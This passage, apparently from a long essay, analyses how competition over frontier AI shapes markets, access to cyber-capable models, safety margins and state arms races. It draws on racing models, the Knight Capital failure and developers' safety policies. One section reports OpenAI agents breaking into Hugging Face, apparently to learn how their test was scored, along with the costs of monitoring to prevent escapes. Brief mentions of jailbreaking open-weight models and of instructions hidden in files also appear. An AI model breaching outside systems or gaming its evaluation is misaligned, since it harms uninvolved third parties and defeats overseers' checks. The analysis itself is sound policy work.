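### Cheaper tokens and AI research

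Demand can also grow because AI gets cheaper. *Elastic Expectations* (Flight, 2026), a note for Citadel Securities, found that token prices fell 40% between the end of June and mid-August. Yet in July, AI spending per employee rose 49% among the top 1% of firms in Ramp's data and 9% at the median firm. In a mature contest for a fixed prize, cheaper tokens would leave total spending unchanged, so the rise suggests that firms were finding new uses for AI or moving money to it from elsewhere.

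One month is weak evidence, and the top 1% cut their spending by nearly 10% in August. If the two figures are comparable, the top 1% still spent about a third more that month than in June. Their spending also includes subscriptions and rented chips, so it doesn't show that frontier models gained. 高 reports in *AI推理前瞻*, a Chinese article on research by the bank Citi, that token prices are falling mainly because software sends each request to the cheapest model able to handle it.

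Frontier developers also have reason to want the best model for their own use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan to use AI to speed up AI research, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. The amended prospectus says the company may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

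This is a contest too, since each developer's research has to keep up with its rivals'. It could continue even if every trading firm and bank switched to open-weight models. But a developer earns nothing from the tokens it uses itself, so customers or investors still have to pay for them.

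## Who gains when the best AI decides the contest

Trading, security and fraud prevention probably can't pay for frontier AI by themselves, but they could make a few companies much richer than their rivals. Those companies might be the ones that use the best models, train them, or supply the compute.

### How a small lead can grow

Suppose two trading firms compete for the same prize every year and spend all their winnings on the next contest. One starts by spending 10% more than the other. If each firm's share of the prize is proportional to its spending, as in the simplest version of Tullock's model, the leader gets 52% every year and its lead never grows. If shares depend on the square of spending, the ratio between the two firms' winnings in year n is

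1.1^(2^n).

The leader then takes 55% of the first prize, 68% of the third and 95% of the fifth. Its rival could borrow to stay in the contest, but only if lenders expect it to recover.

Large firms also gain more from the same model. A model that raises trading revenue by 0.1% would be worth about $40 million a year to Jane Street and $1 million to a firm with revenue of $1 billion. If the model costs $20 million a year, only Jane Street would gain by buying it.

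Developers could benefit in a similar way. If customers can switch easily and all want the best model, a slightly better one could win most of the sales, and the profit could pay for training its successor. Chip designers could also benefit, since electricity may be the scarce input for compute. A data centre that can't get more power will pay a lot for a chip that does 10% more work with the same power, and the designer can spend the profit on the next chip.

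### Citadel's case for a narrow frontier

Ken Griffin, who founded the hedge fund Citadel and the market maker Citadel Securities, thinks the cost of compute protects large firms. In *Citadel's Ken Griffin on AI, US-China Tensions, and US Data Centers* (2026), a Goldman Sachs interview recorded on 2 June, he said that nearly all available compute was in use, so it went to whoever would pay most. He said the big market makers were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it, and that businesses with lower margins "won't be able to bear that cost impact."

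Citadel Securities published its note on the narrowing frontier 11 days later. In it, Nohshad Shah relied on a colleague's argument in *Tokenomics* (Flight, 2026) that high prices push most users towards cheaper models and leave scarce compute to those who earn the most from it. As evidence, Flight noted that Microsoft had cancelled subscriptions to Anthropic's coding tool and that an index of spending on language models had fallen. But the index also falls when developers cut their prices, and Shah mentioned reports that OpenAI was considering a drastic cut. Such a cut would be odd if customers were competing for scarce access. Flight also expected cheaper models to suit most of the economy only until the physical shortages eased.

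Epoch AI, which has no trading business, expects something similar. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, it says a compute shortage would raise the price of frontier models for those willing to pay and move everyday users to smaller models. Those smaller models would keep improving, so everyday users might not end up with worse AI than they have now.

A smaller model is good enough for a company that only wants its meetings transcribed, but a trading firm left with one may have to compete against firms that have better models. The argument therefore matters more in adversarial domains than in the wider economy that Flight and Shah had in mind.

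Both Citadel companies would benefit if investors and would-be rivals believed that small firms couldn't keep up. Shah is head of fixed-income sales for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to Shah's author page for *Some Macro Thoughts*, and so also sells to the people who read these notes.

Griffin made nearly the opposite point in the same interview, saying that AI was eroding companies' competitive advantages "at lightning speed". A colleague had built a system of AI agents that could reproduce an academic finance paper and test it on new data in two to three hours, work that used to take people with master's degrees or PhDs six to eight weeks. A small fund could build such a system too, so it might become more competitive in research even if it fell behind in compute. Trading was also concentrated before such systems existed, with six firms winning 82% of London's speed races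 in 2015.

### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

In cyber security, access to the best model has depended on the developer's permission as well as money. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that 11 partners would get Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. They included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Once Anthropic's $100 million in free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic asked partners to share what they learned where they could.

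JPMorgan was the only bank that Anthropic named as having access to Mythos, though Bank of America also had it, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026). The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* reported that no European government had access when euro-area finance ministers discussed it on 4 May. Germany's central bank argued that European banks couldn't realistically test their defences without the model. The Swiss financial regulator worried that giving it to many banks at once would produce more findings than they could handle.

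Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access, but the White House objected. Some officials thought Anthropic had less compute than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), "Compute is not a constraint."

On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cyber security agency also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Organisations that joined that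 day had just under three months before anyone could download GLM-5.3, while the first group had nearly five.

A week later, Anthropic offered these users an improved model, Mythos 5, and released a public version, Fable 5, which passed risky security questions to a weaker model. On 12 June, it turned both off for every customer because, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government had barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations with the government's approval.

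Since 21 August, Anthropic has let its business customers scan their code with Mythos 5, but they receive only the model's findings and suggested repairs. In October, the company replaced Glasswing membership with three levels of access that any qualifying security team can apply for. The newest model, Mythos 5.2, is still available only to organisations that pass Anthropic's checks.

Choosing partners by how many people an attack would harm makes sense for public safety, but it also favours companies that are already large. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access. It is unknown whether the early partners gained customers from rivals who had to wait.

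### Sell it, ration it or use it

A developer with an excellent price predictor might make more money by trading on it than by selling it. The forum essay *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* argues that developers will do this because a trading edge loses total value as more firms get it. The essay proposes that the total value is inversely proportional to the number of firms with the edge. An edge worth $100 million to one firm would then be worth $50 million in total to two firms, or $25 million each, and $10 million in total to ten.

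That rule is probably too strong. McLean and Pontiff found that about 42% of a signal's return remained after publication, when anyone could trade on it. Even if the rule holds, a developer could sell the model to a single buyer instead of trading with it. A trading firm already has the data, exchange connections and capital, so it might earn more from the model than the developer could, and pay the developer more than trading would. One commenter compares this to shopping centre owners, who rent out their units when they could run the shops themselves. Another points out that open-weight models might let everyone else make the same trades within a year.

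Firms that build price predictors usually keep them for their own use. Levine (2026) writes in *ChatGPT Can't Pick the Stocks* that this is roughly what a quantitative hedge fund does: it trains a model on past prices and buys what the model predicts will rise. AI developers have considered becoming such funds. Google discussed predicting the stock market when Eric Schmidt ran the company. "And then we decided it was illegal," Schmidt said, according to NBC Bay Area's *Google CEO Says Company Doesn't Care About Profits*.

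Google's DeepMind nevertheless discussed a trading venture with the asset manager BlackRock in 2015 and later put more than 20 people on a project of its own. Its AI sometimes beat the market in simulations, but the project faded away. The forum essay also repeats a rumour that the start-up Safe Superintelligence trades using its own models, but it cites only a social media post. There seems to be no good evidence that any frontier developer earns much from trading.

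A developer can sell a model that finds software flaws to many defenders without making it less valuable to each of them. A trader loses money when rivals get the same forecast, but a company that has repaired its software loses nothing when others repair theirs. But an attacker could buy the model too, which gives the developer a reason to ration it. OpenAI also rations access, giving vetted security researchers a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards.

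A developer may also ration a model to protect its lead. In *The Power Game*, a leader is most likely to refuse a sale when its lead is small and the buyer could learn from the model. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that Anthropic traced about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese developers, which had collected some 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. Yet Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Google, one of its main rivals, on the first day, so protecting its lead was probably not the main reason for restricting access.

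Selling scans is a compromise between selling the model and keeping it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that customers who receive only a repair can't steer the model into writing an attack. Anthropic can then sell to many more customers without trusting each of them with Mythos.

### Short leads among developers

Customers seem to favour better models. The investment firm Activant Capital found that on OpenRouter, a model's ranking in ability was the only meaningful predictor of how many tokens it sold. This seems to conflict with Tunguz's finding that 84% of tokens there came from models well below the best. Better models may sell more on average, while the weaker ones sell more in total because there are many of them. In that case, a small lead would bring extra sales without capturing the market.

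The lead also changes quickly. No model has stayed ahead for more than 100 days since GPT-4, according to Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure*. If a model cost $500 million to train and sold well for only 100 days, it would have to earn $5 million a day above its running costs to recover that cost. The same few developers may keep trading the lead, so they could still dominate as a group. But profit isn't yet paying for the next lead, at least at Anthropic, whose operating expenses exceeded its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

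### Cheaper tokens and shared repairs

Prices for Anthropic's restricted models have fallen by about two-thirds since April, even as the models improved. The June prices come from teiss' *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* and the latest prices from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The last column gives the cost of a scan that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million.

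| Month in 2026 | Model | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written | Cost of the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | $25 | $125 | $375 |
| June | Mythos 5 | $10 | $50 | $150 |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $120 |

Cheaper tokens let smaller organisations do more, but only once Anthropic has approved those organisations. Anyone can use open-weight models without approval, and these models have been reaching a given level of cyber ability within months of the first model to reach it.

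Defenders without access to a frontier model can still benefit from one. In response to Breunig's comparison of security to mining, the programmer Simon Willison noted that when someone pays to secure an open-source library, everyone who uses it is safer. If searching a library for vulnerabilities costs $100,000 and 1,000 companies rely on it, they could secure it together for $100 each, whereas a company that wrote its own replacement would have to pay for the whole search.

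Companies may not pay their share, though, because they get the repairs even if they don't. If an attack through the library would cost each of them $20,000, none would fund the search alone, although together they would lose $20 million. A donor can pay instead, and in August Anthropic offered $35 million in credits to groups that help secure open-source software. Traders have no such reason to share what they find.

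### Suppliers of compute

The evidence that gains are concentrated is strongest for suppliers of compute, because they lose little when AI users and developers lose their leads. Open-weight models run on the same chips as closed ones, and Galaxy reports that customers who save money by switching to them spend the savings on more tokens. Rival trading firms all need compute, so a cloud company can earn money whichever firm wins. Jane Street's reported contracts with CoreWeave and Crusoe alone come to about $19 billion.

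The supply chain is narrowest at the manufacture of advanced chips, most of which come from the Taiwanese company TSMC. Griffin cites an estimate that losing access to Taiwan's chips would shrink the American economy by 8% within six months. Chips go into cars and aircraft as well as data centres, so the estimate measures the economy's general dependence on them, but it suggests how hard TSMC would be to replace.

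A particular supplier can still lose its position. Customers can switch to another company's chips, as Citadel Securities has partly done, and new data centres could end the shortage that keeps prices high. Vontobel, an asset manager, thinks users gain most from AI, in benefits that no company records as income. It also notes that several companies now each sell chips, cloud services, models and applications, so one company could profit as both developer and supplier. Trading, security and fraud prevention account for only a small part of the demand for compute, so compute suppliers would probably be almost as powerful without them.

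## Does this competition wear down safety margins?

A safety margin is the testing, checks and restraint, beyond what a system needs to work, that its makers maintain to prevent accidents and misuse. Safety margins take time, and a company with a short lead has little to spare. If a new capability stays exclusive for four months, an extra month of testing before release uses up a quarter of that time. A company may therefore cut its margin to stay ahead, which gives its rivals more reason to cut theirs.

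### A race in which careful teams are slower

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry as a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

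A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters a lot because differences in capability are big compared with anything a team can gain by skipping precautions.

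Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. They all choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s · e more to it than losing. But whenever it wins, it is also ε more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n on average. The gain and the cost balance at

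s = µ/(e · n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams therefore take less care when there are more of them, when they dislike each other more and when skill matters less.

If every team's capability is public, only the two most capable teams matter. Suppose the leader has safety s and is ahead in capability by Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to be less safe by Δ, so winning would be worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s, where e is the fraction of the value a team loses when its rival wins. The second team stops trying to overtake once the leader's safety falls to Δ/e, so the leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller.

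The table applies the model's formulas to four races.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Risk of disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has to take bigger risks to have any chance. More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Extra teams then make it less likely that a weak, careless one wins. With enmity between teams (e) at 0.5 and the importance of capability (µ) at 6, going from two teams to five reduces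 the risk of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

Newer work partly disagrees about the effect of information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a safe pace. This is probably because a firm has less reason to hold back if it can't see whether its rival is doing so. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led human participants to develop unsafely.

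The model's strongest assumptions make the race look worse than most commercial contests. It assumes a single race with a single winner, whereas a trading firm that comes second today can try again tomorrow. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, although some testing also makes a product better. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts all the teams equally.

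If a disaster hurt only the team that caused it, the same reasoning for teams that know nothing would give

s = µ/n + 1 − e.

For five teams with e at 0.5 and µ at 1, safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.7. With e at 1, safety would stay at 0.2, because a team that gets nothing if it loses has little reason to fear causing a disaster.

### Skipping checks to save microseconds

Electronic trading is a good historical test, because firms compete for microseconds and checking an order takes microseconds. Only registered brokers can be members of an American stock exchange, so other traders have to send their orders through a broker. The broker normally checked that the customer could pay and that the order wasn't an obvious mistake. By 2010, some brokers were letting customers skip these checks and send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identity, a practice known as naked access.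 It was faster and cheaper, and it helped customers keep their strategies confidential.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) cited an estimate that naked access accounted for 38% of daily trading in US shares. It gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would place $720 million of orders.

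The SEC worried about the same kind of pressure as in the racing model. Some brokers refused to offer naked access because of the risks, but the SEC thought competition could force them to offer it anyway. In November 2010 it adopted Rule 15c3-5, which banned naked access by requiring every broker with direct access to an exchange to run automatic checks before each order goes out, including when it trades with its own money. The SEC accepted that this would slow trading and could hurt small brokers.

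Safety checks disadvantage a firm less when a rule requires every firm to run them than when it runs them alone. If every broker's checks take five microseconds, orders reach the exchange in the same sequence as before. But a broker can still gain by making its checks faster than its competitors'. Markets Media, a trade publication, reported that firms were using specialised chips to run the checks in nanoseconds. One person it interviewed doubted that checks could be truly effective if firms kept making them quicker and therefore simpler.

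### What went wrong at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a year after most of the rule came into force, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of mistaken trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how it happened.

The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had written new code for it. The code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter originally stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

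In late July, a technician copying the new code to eight servers missed one. When the market opened, the other seven worked correctly, but that one ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own.

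The SEC found many failures in Knight's controls. The firm had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the servers. Its systems did not compare outgoing orders with incoming ones, and no automatic limit stopped trading when the firm's position became too large. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers run Power Peg as well.

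Ordinary carelessness seems to explain most of what the SEC found at Knight better than competition does. The SEC didn't say in its order that Knight was in a hurry or that competition made it skip a check. Knight may have had reason to hurry, because the SEC approved the exchange's programme only four weeks before it started, and a broker that wasn't ready might have lost business to its rivals. A final check on outgoing orders might also have slowed Knight's trading. But a deadline in 2012 can't explain why Knight left old code in place for nine years or failed to test it in 2005, and having someone look at all eight servers would have taken little time and wouldn't have slowed any trades.

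Knight also had a strong financial reason to be careful. One critic of Rule 15c3-5 said suitable systems would cost over $2 million a year to build. At $2 million a year, the money Knight lost would have paid for 230 years of controls. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The year after the losses, Knight merged with the trading firm Getco to form KCG, which Virtu later agreed to buy.

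### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

The evidence that competition affects safety policy is more direct for AI developers, because two of them have written it into their rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened. It would also have to judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards would still have to be stronger than the other developer's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

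Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the 2025 changes. Staying ahead of the least careful rival is a weak requirement on its own. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 8 out of 10 and a rival's scored 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be ahead. The limit on overall risk would have to prevent so large a cut.

That limit works differently for misuse and accidents. If criminals can already get what they want from a careless rival's model, they gain little when OpenAI's model also stops refusing to help them. But a rival's failure to contain its AI agents doesn't make OpenAI's agents any less likely to escape, so lowering OpenAI's safeguards against accidents would add to the total risk whatever other developers had done.

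The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced this policy with a less firm one in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates the plans it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

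Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It admits that this hasn't happened yet. It has also promised to follow the recommendations, which call for stronger safeguards, when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, allows weaker safeguards when a rival is careless.

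Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new policy, thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments at all. His view suggests that competition, Anthropic's stated reason for dropping them, may not be the only one. That competition is also between AI developers, and would exist even if no trading firm or bank bought their models.

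### Models that refuse defenders less

The contest between attackers and defenders has loosened some restrictions more directly. Both OpenAI and Anthropic give vetted security workers models that refuse fewer requests. OpenAI's framework counts this as a safeguard, called trust-based access, on the grounds that approved users won't use the model to cause severe harm. Anthropic's policy similarly allows the company to exempt trusted users from the filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons.

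The case for such exemptions is that defenders and attackers ask for the same things. A defender may need a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious or to test a repair. A model that refuses these requests from everyone stops the defender, while an attacker can download GLM-5.3 and get past its safeguards with simple tricks. Strict refusals could then make software less safe.

A developer could approve the wrong person, or someone could steal an approved account. If this happened with one in 1,000 of 5,000 approved users, five attackers would have a frontier model without its usual restrictions. That could matter a lot for well-defended software such as Chrome, where the best closed models did far better in tests than the open-weight Kimi K3.

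Competition explains these programmes, but they don't necessarily reduce safety overall. Developers have moved part of the safety margin from the model to the vetting process, so their effect on safety depends on how good the vetting is.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

METR found that the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July seemed mainly aimed at learning how their security test was scored. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin also reports that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute that a training run needs. A rival that did without it could train about 20% more on the same chips.

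Pachocki's account describes an error of judgement that a company with no rivals could also make. Testing whether AI can carry out cyber attacks is also inherently hazardous, and a cautious developer would have more reason to do it than a careless one. But competition can make such errors more likely, because a developer with rivals loses more by taking a precaution that may turn out to be unnecessary.

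Suppose monitoring a training run costs $20 million and an escape would cost the company $1 billion. Monitoring is worth the money if it lowers the chance of an escape by more than two percentage points. A company that wrongly estimates the total risk at 1% will skip it, with or without competitors. If monitoring also delays the model and loses $30 million in sales to a rival, it has to lower the risk by more than five points to be worthwhile. A company that correctly estimated a 4% risk would then skip it too. OpenAI has published nothing that shows whether its own reasoning was closer to the first company's or the second's.

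OpenAI's next steps don't fit a simple race to the bottom. In August, it paused training for about two weeks and put its largest run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this to the break-in and to early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyber security, which requires stronger safeguards.

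By November, OpenAI was monitoring its models in most uses, including all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. It was willing to slow down despite its competitors, although a break-in at another company prompted some of these changes. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so its clause about rivals may change.

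### When safety helps a company compete

Buyers who face opponents have good reasons to pay for safety. An attacker can try to trick a bank's AI into approving a payment, or hide instructions in a file that a security agent will read. A trading firm whose model behaves strangely in a volatile market can lose more in an hour than it gained from the model in a year. These customers need reliability and resistance to manipulation more than a company that only transcribes its meetings does, and a developer that neglects those qualities could lose sales.

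*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this effect in a different racing model. Two developers divide a market in proportion to their speed, and buyers reject an unsafe product if they find out about it. If skipping precautions made a developer 50% faster, that developer would get 60% of the market against a careful rival, instead of half. If precautions only slowed development, taking them would be more profitable once the chance of discovery was above one in six. If they also cost a tenth of the market's value, the chance would have to be above one in three.

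Outside inspection could make discovery more likely. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

However, buyers mostly pay for safety that protects themselves. Knight's mistaken orders helped move the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5%, so other people traded at the wrong prices. Hugging Face was the victim of an evaluation it had no part in. A bank choosing between two models may not care how carefully each developer contained its agents during training, because an escape would probably harm someone else.

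A common rule can cover these outsiders and also leave the competitors better off. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, five teams that know nothing, with e and µ both at 1, choose a safety level of 0.2. Because they all cut safety equally, each still has only a one in five chance of winning, and its expected payoff is 0.04. If a rule forced them all to be completely safe, their chances of winning would stay the same, but each team's expected payoff would rise fivefold to 0.2.

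The rule would need enforcement, though. A team that secretly cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 would win about 30% of the time and raise its expected payoff to 0.27. Firms can also break a rule through carelessness, as Knight did when it lacked controls that Rule 15c3-5 already required.

OpenAI has proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. But it hasn't specified the first threshold or how a developer would pass it. Regulators can also reduce the reward for speed, as batch auctions would in trading.

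Rule 15c3-5 was relatively easy to apply because every order has to pass through a broker to reach an American exchange. AI development has no single point where a regulator can require a check, and some of the strongest open-weight models come from companies outside the United States. Anthropic's policy therefore recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including the evidence of safety they expect from developers.

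## Arms races between states

Countries competing over AI have the same reason as companies not to hold back alone. Commercial competition can become competition between governments when a model is both a product and a weapon. If Anthropic sells a model that finds software flaws, American hacking ability grows even if no official asked for it, and China's government has to decide how to respond. A better fraud detector would worry a foreign government much less.

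The American government already seems to be reacting to China. An early draft of an executive order asked developers to submit new models for government security tests 90 days before release. The White House withdrew it in May 2026 because it worried that the wait would hurt American companies competing with China, according to The Next Web. The order President Trump signed on 2 June is voluntary and asks for no more than 30 days. The Next Web also relays a report that Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency to adapt Mythos, possibly for attacks on networks in countries such as China and Iran.

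### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described an arms race as two countries reacting to each other:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of armament, such as their yearly military spending, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. The reaction terms k and l measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. Richardson called a and b "fatigue" because they measure how much the burden of a country's own arms holds it back. The last terms, g and h, are grievances that would make a country arm even if the other had no weapons. They are negative if there is goodwill.

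If both countries have grievances, the race settles when ab is greater than kl and escalates otherwise. When it settles, the first country's spending ends up at

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl).

Suppose two countries start with no arms, and grievances alone would raise each country's annual spending by $1 billion a year. In the settling race below, k and l are 0.2 and a and b are 0.4, so ab is 0.16 and kl is 0.04. The escalating race swaps those values.

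| Years since the start | Each country's yearly spending, settling race | Escalating race |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $3.2 billion | $8.6 billion |
| 10 | $4.3 billion | $32 billion |
| 20 | $4.9 billion | $268 billion |
| Eventually | $5 billion | No limit |

Goodwill doesn't always prevent escalation. With g and h both at −1 in the second race, spending would fall to zero if each country started below $5 billion, but would rise without limit if each started above it. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, quotes Richardson's opinion that much of what people blame on aggression is really defensiveness.

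Richardson tested the model on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The fit was excellent, but it used only four data points. Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that arms industries inside each country could have produced the same growth even if the countries were not reacting to each other. Later studies found little evidence that countries' military spending follows stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan came closer than most, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

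The equations are therefore more useful for working out what would speed up or slow a race than for predicting one. Rising AI spending in America and China isn't enough to show an arms race, because customer demand could be growing in both countries. Better evidence would be one government changing its policy because the other country's AI had improved, as the White House apparently did when it shortened the testing period.

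### Reaction and restraint in AI

In AI, k is large if a government responds to a rival's better model by buying more compute, relaxing safety tests or giving its own models to its hackers. Restraint, a, has to get stronger as a country's own AI improves. Electricity shortages, rising training costs and safety rules that become stricter as models become more dangerous could all have this effect. A fixed 30-day test wouldn't, because it delays a weak model as much as a powerful one.

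Commercial demand can weaken restraint because a frontier model brings in revenue, while a warship keeps costing taxpayers money. Suppose the states' reactions to each other's arms, k and l, are both 0.3, and the restraining effects of cost, a and b, are both 0.4. The race settles because ab, at 0.16, is greater than kl, at 0.09. If sales covered enough of the cost to halve a and b, ab would fall to 0.04 and the race would escalate. Trading firms and banks could contribute to this even if they had no interest in the rivalry, though they would probably pay for only a small part of frontier AI.

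Whether an arms race settles also depends on what governments react to. Richardson considered a race in which each country reacts only to the gap between its own arms and its rival's. That race always settles, because the countries stop reacting once they are level. But a government may fear a rival's model that can break into its hospitals even if its own models are just as good, and then matching the rival won't end the race.

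### When more searching helps attackers, then defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked who benefits when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their model of software flaws, a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. Each finds flaws at random, the defender repairs every flaw it finds, and nobody adds new ones. The number that only the attacker knows about is, on average,

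A · (N − D)/N.

The table assumes 100 flaws and equally good searches.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once each side finds over half, more searching mostly helps the defender fix flaws that the attacker would have used. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a defender with few troops leaves gaps in the line and one with enough troops can cover all of it. They doubt it holds for missile defence, because interceptors sometimes miss and very many of them would get in each other's way.

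Two independent teams could find out which phase applies to a program by searching the same version for flaws before anyone repairs it. If the defenders' team found more than half of the flaws the other team found, further equal investment should favour defence. The repeated searches of curl can't settle this, because developers repaired flaws between searches. A large overlap could also mean that the two teams' models are similar and missed the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that such similarity helps the defender, as long as the attacker's model is similar too.

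The assumption that defenders repair every flaw they find matters a lot. If they repaired only half, an attacker would have about 50 usable flaws instead of 9 once each side had found 90. More searching by both sides would then never favour defence. Software can also keep gaining new flaws, so defenders have to find and repair them faster than developers add them.

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), Guo, Potter and colleagues expected AI to favour attackers in the short term and perhaps defenders later. At the time, defenders weren't yet widely using AI to repair flaws. Models have since become much better at finding flaws, but curl's maintainers still can't keep up with the reports, so the shift towards defenders may depend more on repairing flaws than on getting better at finding them.

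### Why Mythos went offline

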